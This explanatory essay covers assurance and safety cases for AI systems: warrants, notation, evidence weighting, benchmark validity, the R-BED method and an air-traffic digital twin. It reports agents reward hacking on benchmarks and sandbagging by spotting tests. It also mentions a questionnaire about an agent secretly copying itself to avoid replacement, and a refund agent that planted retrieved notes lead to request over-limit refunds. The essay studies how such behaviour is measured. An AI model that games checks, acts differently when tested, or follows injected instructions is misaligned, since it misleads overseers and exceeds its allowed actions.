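# Assurance arguments for AI systems: what each test supports and what it does not

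## What is an assurance argument, and why is a test score not one?

An assurance argument is a structured, written argument that links evidence about a system to a claim about how the system will behave in use. The document that contains it is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades. In 2024 researchers and government institutes began sketching them for AI systems, where much of the evidence comes from tests.

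A test score can look like a complete assurance argument. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) games the check on its work instead of doing the work. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, this benchmark has 25 scenarios, and the model that cheated least in them was GPT-6.2 Astra, made by OpenAI, with a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%.

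Suppose an accounting firm wants an agent that runs on Opus 5.5 to reconcile its supplier invoices. The rate of 4.1%, which sounds tolerable, is only one of several fair figures for that model. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on ten kinds of work and reported an average of 11%. Most of its test environments combine a hard assignment with a clue that leads to an illegitimate shortcut. The model's rate was 0% in five of the ten categories, including creative writing and software engineering. In mathematical research, where a typical task was to prove an open conjecture independently while a link to someone else's claimed proof was within reach, the rate was 62%.

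Readers can also confuse models with similar names. The 0.8% in one set of results is for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the 47% in the other is for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Testers also define cheating differently. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Phan and colleagues also count breaches of expectations that the assignment only implies, reasoning that no employer lists every dishonest way to finish a job.

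The firm would also want to know how independent the tester is. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and keeps editorial control over them, but it also runs private evaluations for AI labs. The chip maker NVIDIA helped it develop 12 of the other benchmarks. NVIDIA's own models did badly on this one, which is slight evidence that the relationship didn't bias the results in NVIDIA's favor.

Gray Swan warns that agents meet opportunities to cheat like these many times a day, so small rates add up. If the invoice agent met 20 a day, with an independent 4.1% chance of cheating each time, it would cheat at least once on 57% of days. This figure is a guess, because nobody has shown that the firm's invoices offer the same opportunities as the 25 scenarios.

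*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the general problem. The rate of harm that testers observe depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the way they sample trials. Changing any of the last four can change the rate, even if the model stays the same. Kaur works for a security vendor, which may have a commercial interest in more elaborate testing, but the spread of figures for Opus 5.5 illustrates the point independently.

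### Claim, evidence and warrant

The firm lacks a reason to apply a score from somebody else's scenarios to its own invoices. In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a reason a warrant. The claim is what somebody wants others to accept, the evidence is the set of facts they point to, and the warrant is why those facts support the claim. As Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, engineers now use "argument" for roughly what Toulmin called the warrant, though the word used to mean the whole case.

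With invented numbers, the firm's argument might run to three lines:

The claim is that from January to June, the invoice agent (this model version, with this surrounding software and read-only access to the ledger) will copy an old reconciliation instead of working out a new one in fewer than 1 in 100 jobs. The evidence is that the agent copied an old reconciliation twice in 1,000 test jobs where one was available. The warrant is that the firm drew the test jobs at random from last year's work, expects this year's work to be similar, and tested the same configuration it will deploy.

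Only the middle line resembles a benchmark score. A critic can challenge the third line by giving a specific reason for doubt, called a defeater. For example, the firm may have taken on foreign suppliers in January, or the agent may be able to tell a test job from a real one. The published benchmarks mostly lack the third line, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge this. In their view, a low score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

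Kaur lists three conditions that any inference from test to use must meet, and they are a good first check on a warrant. The test needs enough trials to tell a real difference from noise. Its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use. A pass must also reflect a lasting property of the system rather than familiarity with that particular test. The firm's random draw from last year's jobs helps meet the second condition but does little to meet the third.

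Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. Classical logic separates reasoning from subject matter, so anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction must accept its conclusion, whatever the topic. Toulmin worked on contested fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up that separation. Rushby's objection is strong for a large case with hundreds of steps, where a reviewer needs to check the logic apart from the engineering, but weaker for the steps that link evidence directly to claims. Logic alone won't settle whether an agent that ignores planted bait will also handle invoices honestly, because the answer depends on facts about agents and invoices. Rushby, too, accepts that such steps are inductive, meaning that the evidence can strongly support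 the claim without proving it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a case about AI that helps to review tenders, where no answer key exists. The evaluators prepared 200 synthetic tenders, had human-AI pairs and human-human pairs assess them under the same protocol, and compared how closely the members of each pair agreed. The write-up lists the resulting files (the dataset, the statistical report, the expert reviews, the protocol and scripts) and links them to the argument they support, which is good practice and makes the limit of the evidence easy to see. The comparison can support a claim that the AI agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. A claim that its assessments are correct would need a further warrant, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

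### Two ways to draw an argument

Real cases are much longer than three lines. A claim rests on subclaims, those rest on further subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence. Two notations are widely used to draw this structure.

| Part of the argument | Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) | Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Goal", a rectangle | "Claim", an ellipse |
| Warrant | "Strategy", a parallelogram, with an optional "justification" in an oval beside it | "Argument", a node between claim and evidence that holds the justification |
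| Evidence | "Solution", a circle | "Evidence", a rectangle |
| Conditions | "Context" and "assumption" nodes at the side | "Side-warrant", a condition under which the step is sound |

In GSN, the firm's claim would be at the top, with an arrow down to a strategy such as "argue from a random sample of past jobs" and another from the strategy to a circle for the test report. Context nodes would hold the model version and the ledger permissions. A CAE diagram would look much the same, but with the arrows pointing up from evidence to claim. The larger difference is in how people use them. CAE users put more emphasis on justifying each step, and their text can be long, while GSN users put more emphasis on the overall structure. GSN also lets an author connect a goal directly to its evidence, without a strategy in between.

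Rushby objects to that freedom because readers will fill the gap with different reasons and never find out that they disagree. The objection seems right for AI systems. A diagram can put a circle containing "0.8%" under a rectangle containing "the agent works honestly" and leave out why the figure would support the claim, which is the part the accounting firm needs.

### From reactors to AI

The British nuclear industry began to use safety cases for reactor design after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation in 1965 made them compulsory. These early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American type of reactor whose safety functions, including emergency shutdown, relied more on computers. Engineers had no good way to fit the computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument linking the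 evidence to the safety goals.

The British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change. It is hard to tell how much of that fall the safety cases caused. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*) reviewed six British industries that use safety cases, including railways and civil aviation, and found that each had also gone through large economic and technical changes.

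Aircraft software relies on a checklist instead. Its guidelines, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical code without stating the reasoning behind them, though they allow an assurance case as one way to justify an alternative method. This approach has worked well. When Rushby wrote in 2015, nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements for the software. AI agents that are a few months old have no such record to justify relying on a checklist, which is a large part of the case for spelling out the argument.

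By the 1990s, safety cases were written in prose that made their arguments hard to find. Researchers at the University of York complained in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to find the argument in them. York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to fix this, and Tim Kelly extended it in a doctoral thesis. The London firm Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). In 1996 the UK Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement, and its standard later defined one as an argument for a system's safety that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and that covers one stated use in one stated setting. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 uses the broader term "assurance case" for an auditable document that uses systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions to support a top-level claim about any property of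 a system.

AISI cited the defence definition in 2024, when it announced a programme to sketch safety cases for AI models more advanced than any then in existence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues set out how a developer of the most capable models might write one. They divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They stress that neither a pile of relevant information nor a checklist of good practice is enough, since neither explains why the system is safe enough. Critics doubt that the explanation always helps, and say that it can create false confidence. The paper's own sketch is based on inability, meaning that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For more dangerous models, they write, developers could argue instead that safeguards work, or that the system will not use its abilities to do catastrophic harm.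 Both claims are difficult to support by looking at the model alone.

### The model and the configured system

A language model by itself turns an input into an output. A configured system is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating setting. Most of the harms that worry users come from the configured system. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments for problems including unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access, none of which a model could cause with no account, files or browser.

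The configured system includes a scaffold, often called a harness by testers, which is the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools and passes on results. In a travel-booking assistant, the scaffold might turn "a weekend in Lisbon" into a flight search and a hotel search, send each to a website and return the results to the model. Phan and colleagues ran six models first in their developers' own scaffolds and then in a general-purpose one. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's average changed little, from 51.7% to 49.2%, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematical research and more than doubled in board games.

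*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains why a model's answers may be a poor guide to an agent's conduct. A questionnaire might tell the model in a few sentences that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, then ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would instead receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, an email about an upgrade and deployment instructions, and would have to work out for itself that any of this concerned it. It could also act on its conclusion, whereas the questionnaire allows only a yes or a no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question still open. The scaffold swap in *CheatBench* offers only indirect support for their argument, because it compares two scaffolds rather than a bare model with an agent.

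A system's behavior depends on how its parts connect as well as on the parts themselves. Its topology is the pattern of those connections, meaning which agents, tools or machines exchange information and how it passes between them. In an old string of Christmas lights with the bulbs wired one after another, a single dead bulb darkens the whole string. If the same bulbs are wired side by side, the rest stay lit. Rushby similarly warns that showing that an aircraft's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aircraft is safe.

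Some configured systems are too costly or too dangerous to test where they will work, so engineers test them in a digital twin, a virtual replica of a real system that is updated with data from that system. For example, a water company might keep a computer model of its pipes, update it with live pressure readings, and close a valve in the model before closing the real one.

Every system also has an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. A robot lawnmower's manual may specify dry grass and slopes up to a certain steepness, so wet grass is outside its operating domain. For the accounting firm, the domain might be invoices in English, in pounds, from suppliers already in the ledger. If all 1,000 test jobs fell within that range, the three-line argument gives the firm no reason to trust the agent with an invoice in Polish.

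## How is a test tied to the claim it supports?

The accounting firm's test produced a spreadsheet of 1,000 rows, two of them marked "copied". Getting from that spreadsheet to a decision to use the invoice agent takes four steps, and each step needs its own warrant.

| Step | What must be true | How it could fail at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| From the recorded result to a property measured in the tested configuration | The testers ran the configuration they meant to run, and the scoring worked | The script that looks for copied figures misses a copy whose rows are in a new order |
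| From the measured property to the property in the claim | A low count means that the agent does the work, and nothing else explains it | The agent had no permission to open the folder of old reconciliations |
| From the property in the test to the same property in use | Jobs, conditions and configuration in use resemble those in the test | In March the firm connects the agent to a second ledger |
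| From the property in use to the judgment that it is good enough | The firm knows what a copied reconciliation costs and how many it can stand | One copied reconciliation hides a large fraud |

The wording of a claim determines how far each step in the argument goes beyond the test result. The claim that an agent "copies an old reconciliation in fewer than 1 in 100 jobs" stays close to what the script counted. The claim that it "reconciles invoices honestly" may sound similar, but it needs far more evidence, because an agent can be dishonest without copying anything.

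### From the record to a measurement

A software test can fail to support a claim because of mistakes made before anyone interprets the results. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list several in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. Testers may test the wrong version of the software or depart from the procedure. Errors may be introduced between collecting the results and analyzing them. The oracle, the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct, may be faulty.

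Oracles, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, are a particular worry in AI tests because many outputs have no single right form. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 81% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected, and 17% used a language model as a judge at least some of the time.

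*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) treats test results as data that become evidence only when someone links them to a claim. It recommends that the firm keep the results together with their provenance: the test set, the oracle, the platform and the exact versions of everything. A cryptographic checksum can reveal whether any part of this package has been altered.

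### What the evidence is and what it means

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing assurance cases. It builds on Claims, Arguments, Evidence and splits the use of evidence into two claims, one about "something measured", such as no failures in a given number of tests, and one about "something useful", such as 99% reliability. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) later summarizes the method and describes the measured claim as what the evidence is and the useful claim as what it means.

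A case from the Second World War illustrates the difference. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. These counts included only planes that had survived, so they showed how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down, not which part most needed armor. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armor where the returning planes had the fewest holes. The invoice test could mislead in a similar way if the firm threw out every job in which the agent crashed, since the agent might crash more often when it tried a shortcut.

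In Assurance 2.0, a theory usually connects the measured claim to the useful one. A theory here is a separate account by specialists of how a test method works and which conclusions it can support. Aircraft software has such theories, so engineers can explain, for example, why a certain pattern of test coverage shows that every part of a program's code can run. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI evaluation lacks theories that would let anyone assure behavior with quantifiable confidence. This seems to me the hardest problem in the chain from test to claim, because better record-keeping does not solve it.

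Official guidance can also leave out the link between evidence and claim. *Annexe 5*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example in which the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that its training included inputs designed to cause errors, and the evidence is proof that this training took place. That evidence supports a claim about what the developers did, but someone would have to test the trained system to find out whether the training worked.

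Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how far a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. One measure they recommend comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how probable it would be if C were false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that does the work properly passes a test 95% of the time, and an agent that habitually takes shortcuts passes 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely from the proper worker, so a firm that was 50% confident its agent works properly should become 95% confident after a pass. Now suppose the shortcut-taker recognizes nine in ten tests as tests and does the work properly in those. It passes 86% of the time, so a pass is only about 1.1 times as likely from the proper worker, and the same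 result should raise the firm's confidence only from 50% to 52%.

By the same mathematics, varied tests tend to support a claim more than repeated ones do. After several successful tests, another success of the same kind is expected, so it adds little. The firm might learn more by reading the steps the agent took on a few ordinary jobs.

A compound claim needs support for each of its parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. The paper treats detection and the time it takes separately. Strong evidence of detection can't make up for serious doubt about the deadline, and the case fails if nobody can remove or reduce that doubt.

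### When a benchmark measures something else

Psychologists have long had to connect test scores with properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. They call such a property a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support claims about the construct.

Bean and colleagues apply the idea to AI by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The inference from score to claim can fail at any of these points.

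The link between a test and the claim it supports can fail because people disagree about how to define what is being tested. Of the benchmarks that defined their phenomenon, 48% used a contested definition, and "harmlessness" is a typical example. The link can also fail because of the choice of tasks. A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

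A test's metric can leave out something important even when the task is realistic. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through robots and other physical machines, warns against measuring only task completion. By that measure, a robot that hits somebody with its arm and then delivers a cup of tea has succeeded. The survey proposes a "safe-success rate", the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task without an unacceptable violation.

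About 53% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures need some caution because the articles date from 2018 to 2024 and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. But the bar for "some evidence" was low, since it included authors who merely suggested that their design captured what users want.

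*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number. Many benchmarks then average several such numbers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that a composite score can't support a claim about one component, so it examines whether HarmBench, one part of a larger safety benchmark, measures a single tendency to decline harmful requests. Even a high HarmBench score would not show whether the model recognizes harm or simply refuses many requests.

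Researchers can test such rival explanations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for scoring whether a study has addressed pattern matching, memorization and plain obedience to instructions, and whether it can distinguish its construct from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The accounting firm could run a similar check by instructing the agent to copy an old reconciliation in a few extra jobs. If the agent couldn't copy one even when told to, the low count would reflect its lack of access.

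Another check is to compare benchmarks with each other. A benchmark's scores should correlate with scores on tests of related properties (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents this approach as promising. Policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics in general, and researchers can estimate that ability by applying formal models to results from the many existing mathematics benchmarks.

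*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which gathered results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, points out that few if any benchmarks have established validity, so a new one can only be compared with others that may themselves be invalid. Agreement between benchmarks is also weaker evidence when they share material, and 43% of those in Bean and colleagues' review reused data from earlier ones. Correlations are better evidence that one benchmark measures the wrong thing than that a whole family of benchmarks measures the right one.

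### From the test to use, and from use to a decision

Even a valid score describes only behavior in a test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive criterion validity" for whether a score predicts performance in deployment, and argues that benchmark success and deployment value remain "systematically disconnected". To check whether the invoice agent's score predicts its performance in deployment, the firm would have to compare test results with a sample of reconciliations from real use.

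Bloomfield and Rushby regard safety as a property of a system in its environment. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. By that standard, nobody could certify a language model as safe for accounting in general.

A lack of recorded harm does not prove much by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that it may reflect limited use, cautious operators or chance. If no copied reconciliation is known after six months, the reason might be only that nobody looked for one.

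Whether a system is good enough depends on costs and tolerances as well as test results. Two copied reconciliations in 1,000 jobs give an upper bound of about 0.7% on the rate of copying, below the firm's 1% limit. But the firm has to justify that limit, and Assurance 2.0 doesn't supply one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that practitioners must propose thresholds that suit their system and the risks of deploying it.

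*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating configured systems that keeps three separate records, so that passing a test is not treated as approval to deploy. One record holds the test results, another the assessment of what they show about each claim, and the third the decision about deployment. A manager can then reject a system that passed its tests, or allow a limited trial of one that has open questions, without changing the evidence.

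### A confidence argument for each link

Hawkins and colleagues separate the argument that a system is safe from the argument for having confidence in that safety argument. They mark a link between two elements of a Goal Structuring Notation diagram with a small black rectangle. The rectangle points to a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing that link.

Hawkins and colleagues mark links between claims, links to background information and links to evidence. Each confidence argument has to give grounds for believing the link, identify gaps in knowledge about it ("assurance deficits"), and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable. For evidence, the writer must also show that it is trustworthy and appropriate to the claim. They find trustworthiness generally easier to argue. The firm's checksum, for example, helps to show that its results are intact, but not that copying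 is the right thing to count.

The worked example is a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. A word processor might have corrupted the document, somebody might have cited the wrong version, or a patient might have altered the pump. For each doubt, the argument's writer considers how likely contrary evidence is and how much it would damage the rest of the argument. A corrupted document would do little damage, because tests of the actual pump would reveal the error.

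The example also shows how an unclear definition can undermine a claim. The argument separates doses the patient requested from doses the patient didn't request. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so the definition has to make clear whether a dose triggered by an attacker counts as requested. A similar problem could arise at the accounting firm if an employee told the agent to reuse last month's figures.

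Hawkins and colleagues concede that writing a confidence argument for every link may be too much work in a large safety argument, and suggest starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk. They report that their approach makes safety arguments clearer and smaller, but their experience with it is only preliminary.

Small doubts also accumulate. If the firm were 95% confident in each of its four steps, multiplying the figures would give 81% confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a more cautious calculation, which adds the four 5% doubts together and gives 80%. They use such figures only for arguments that have already passed a logical review, and mainly to decide where more work is worthwhile. This caution is reasonable because Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for quantifying confidence and found that all of them could produce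 implausible results.

### The fields of a bounded claim

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, uses one top-level claim for every system, which is that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The claim means little until somebody defines the scope. A bounded claim defines it with eight fields. The table fills in these fields for the invoice agent and compares them with the entries in R-BED and the survey of embodied intelligence.

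| Field | Invoice agent | R-BED | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | This model, prompt and surrounding software | Separate entries for the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and more | System and model versions, robot body and tools |
| Topology | One agent reading one ledger | No separate entry; "workflow" is closest | No separate entry; "system configuration" is closest |
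| Operating conditions | Invoices in English and pounds from known suppliers | Tested operating conditions | Task distribution, environment and operating domain |
| Coverage | 1,000 jobs drawn at random from last year's work | No separate entry; a supported claim must specify its population | No separate entry; "evaluation conditions" is closest |
| Challenger | The firm's own staff | How independent the producer of the evidence was | No entry |
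| Threshold fixed in advance | Fewer than 1 in 100 jobs | Required before testing for any claim about a rate | Capability requirements and acceptable-risk criteria, with no rule on timing |
| Uncertainty | Upper bound of about 0.7% | Required | The argument should show where uncertainty remains |
| Period | January to June | Evidence date, review date and optional expiry date | Changes that require revalidation, but no date |

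The differences partly reflect the systems each author had in mind. A robot's braking distance changes when it carries a heavier load, so the survey says a deployment boundary should cover payloads, workspace and how close people may come. It rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad. It also lists the authority structure, meaning who may permit the system to do what. R-BED handles this mainly through permissions and limits on the agent's actions.

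R-BED is stricter about the test itself. It requires firms to set the threshold before testing, which is valuable because a firm that picks a threshold after seeing two failures in 1,000 can always pick one it has met. The survey gives firms more room to set the threshold afterwards.

Both lists cover topology, or how agents are connected, poorly. This hardly matters for a single agent with one ledger, but it could matter a great deal for agents that pass work to each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests another useful entry, the decision people will use the score to make. A benchmark too narrow to certify a system may still show whether a repair made any difference.

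### R-BED's four statuses and its refund agent

Srivastava, an independent researcher, gives each important claim one of four statuses:

- Supported (bounded): adequate evidence supports the claim for the stated population, versions, period and conditions. If the claim concerns a rate, the upper bound must be no higher than the threshold.
- Refuted: admissible evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.
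- Unresolved: the evidence is inadequate in some crucial respect, such as coverage, validity, independence or uncertainty.
- Not applicable: a written justification, open to review, explains why the claim doesn't apply.

Srivastava illustrates the statuses with a customer-support agent that can issue refunds up to a limit, after approval. The agent and all its test results are invented. The main danger is that somebody plants instructions in a document the agent retrieves. The agent might then request a refund above the limit while sending the customer a sensible reply, so a test that scored only the replies would miss the problem.

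The claim that a retrieved note cannot override the refund policy allows no exceptions, so a single violation would refute it. Testers plant notes in 20 scenarios, and in three of them the agent requests a refund above the limit, which refutes the claim.

Another claim is that a check on the company's server rejects such refunds whatever the model does. Here the threshold for the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%. The testers force 25 requests through, and none results in a completed refund. But with only 25 trials, the upper bound is 13.7%, so the claim remains unresolved. Nobody has tested how quickly the company would detect a breach.

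The company then adds an independent authorization service, and a reviewer from outside the build team forces 60 requests. Again none succeeds. The upper bound is now 6.0%, and the test supports the claim for that build, payment gateway and period.

The retest had a larger sample, but it also used a new control and a more independent tester, so its 60 trials can't simply be added to the earlier 25. The claim about planted notes still fails, because the notes still lead the agent to request forbidden refunds and the new service only stops the money from being paid out.

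Even 6.0% would be an alarming failure rate for a payment system. Srivastava chose the 10% threshold for a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds, and writes that a general release would need a far lower threshold. A further claim, that no unauthorized refund is ever completed, remains unresolved because there is no evidence from production-like conditions. As a result, the agent may handle 5% of support tickets for 30 days, with the server-side controls in place.

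The rules have a gap for claims about rates. Taken literally, they leave a claim unresolved whenever the upper bound on the failure rate is above the threshold, even if the agent failed all 20 trials. The general definition of "refuted" presumably covers this case, but an explicit rule would be better. For example, the claim could count as refuted when the lower bound on the failure rate is also above the threshold.

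Srivastava reports no empirical validation of R-BED. A script reproduces the arithmetic of the example, but nobody has tested whether trained reviewers would assign the same status to the same claim, or whether the method improves decisions. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. If the accounting firm's script missed most copied reconciliations, its claim about the invoice agent could still receive the status "supported".

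## How is a test environment shown to represent the real one?

The accounting firm could test its agent on last year's jobs, which were at least real. An air traffic service can't hand an untried agent a sky full of airliners, so it has to use simulated ones, and its argument then needs an extra premise. Suppose an agent runs a simulated sector of London airspace for 1,000 hours and never lets two aircraft come too close:

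1. In the digital twin, the agent kept all aircraft safely apart.
2. The twin matches the real airspace in every respect that affects whether aircraft stay apart.
3. Therefore the agent would keep aircraft apart in the real airspace, under the same conditions.

The 1,000 hours support only the first line. If every simulated pilot turns as soon as the agent gives an instruction, another 10,000 hours will provide no evidence about real pilots, who take time to react. The second line is a claim about the twin, so it needs its own evidence and warrant, and critics can raise separate defeaters against it.

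The second line requires the twin to be realistic only in the ways that matter for the claim being tested. If the claim is that aircraft stay apart, the pilots' reaction times matter but the color of the aircraft doesn't. An error in the simulated wind also matters a great deal for that claim, but hardly at all for the claim that the agent sends its instructions in the right format. For each known difference between the twin and the airspace, the testers therefore have to ask whether it could have changed the result.

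### Accuracy, fidelity and intended use

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic management. It has built a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, to train and test AI agents for air traffic control. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft assurance case for the twin.

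Accuracy and fidelity are separate properties of a digital twin of an airspace, though people often confuse them. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches ground-truth data, by a chosen measure and threshold. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace. It includes completeness (whether all the relevant parts are there), resolution (whether they are detailed enough) and plausibility (whether anything breaks a physical law or behaves oddly). Engineers also use "fidelity" more broadly, for how well a replica matches the real system in whatever respects a claim depends on. The narrower sense is useful because a twin can be accurate without having high fidelity. For example, a twin with no thunderstorms might predict every fair-weather flight almost perfectly but would be a poor place to test how an agent copes with storms.

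Neither property has a single value for the whole twin. One of Bluebird's tools uses a large language model to generate traffic scenarios on a grid whose points are 20 nautical miles apart. This spacing is a workable compromise for determining roughly which aircraft will get in each other's way, but it is too coarse for checking that two aircraft stay 5 nautical miles apart, the usual minimum. The tool therefore converts each scenario into a more detailed airspace before an agent works on it.

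### How engineers judge a simulation's credibility

In 2003 foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The shuttle broke up on its return. Five years later NASA issued a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. It grades a simulation on eight factors, including verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the equations describe the real thing), the quality of the inputs, and whether people have used the simulation successfully for similar purposes.

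The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published another standard, V&V 40, in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. Its users first define the question and the model's role in answering it. The more a decision relies on the model, and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be. A computer model of a stent needs less validation if it helps engineers choose which prototype to test in the laboratory than if it replaces the laboratory test. By the same reasoning, using Bluebird's twin to weed out poor agents requires less evidence than using it to justify putting an agent in charge of real aircraft.

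Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEAL-DT* that both standards tie credibility to intended use. Their framework for digital twins in security work applies the same principle to individual results. A simulation can run without a fault and give the same answer every time, while its attached record states that the data were synthetic or the model was uncalibrated.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road. It requires them to state the scope of the simulation tool, demonstrate that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and show how its results correlate with physical tests. UN guidelines on assessing automated vehicles list five properties to examine: what the simulation can do, how well it reproduces real data, how sound its data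 and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain. The guidelines also include track and road tests.

These requirements are hardest to meet where simulation is most useful. A manufacturer cannot safely stage a truck shedding its load at full speed, for example, so it has no physical results to compare with the simulated ones. It can only validate the simulation tool on milder versions of the event and argue that the tool remains valid for the severe one.

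### Project Bluebird's case for its twin

The top claim in Keane and colleagues' case is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". This is vague on its own, so six context statements define its terms.

| Term | What the context statement settles |
|---|---|
| En route UK airspace | Civil flights between 19,500 and 66,000 feet under London Area Control. The lower, more changeable airspace around London's airports appears only in simplified form |
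| UK Basic Training | The exercises and artificial sector that NATS uses to train new controllers, plus some simpler layouts for training agents |
| Digital twin | Software that replays recorded radar, instructions, flight plans and weather, and predicts where aircraft will go next |
| Sufficient fidelity | Completeness, resolution and plausibility, at the level the use requires |
| Sufficient accuracy | A measure of error, a way to summarize it and a threshold |
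| Intended uses | "What if" predictions for training and testing AI agents |

The last entry limits the claim most. The twin might one day help to redesign airspace or train human controllers, but the case covers neither use and includes no claim of safety. Keane and colleagues argue that live operation would need a safety case with stricter thresholds and a search for ways the twin can fail.

Four arguments support the top claim, and each relies on the one before it. If a simulated aircraft is three miles from where the real one was, the radar record might be wrong, the digital twin might have processed an instruction incorrectly, or its physics might be inaccurate. Keane and colleagues separate these causes by changing what they treat as the truth at each stage.

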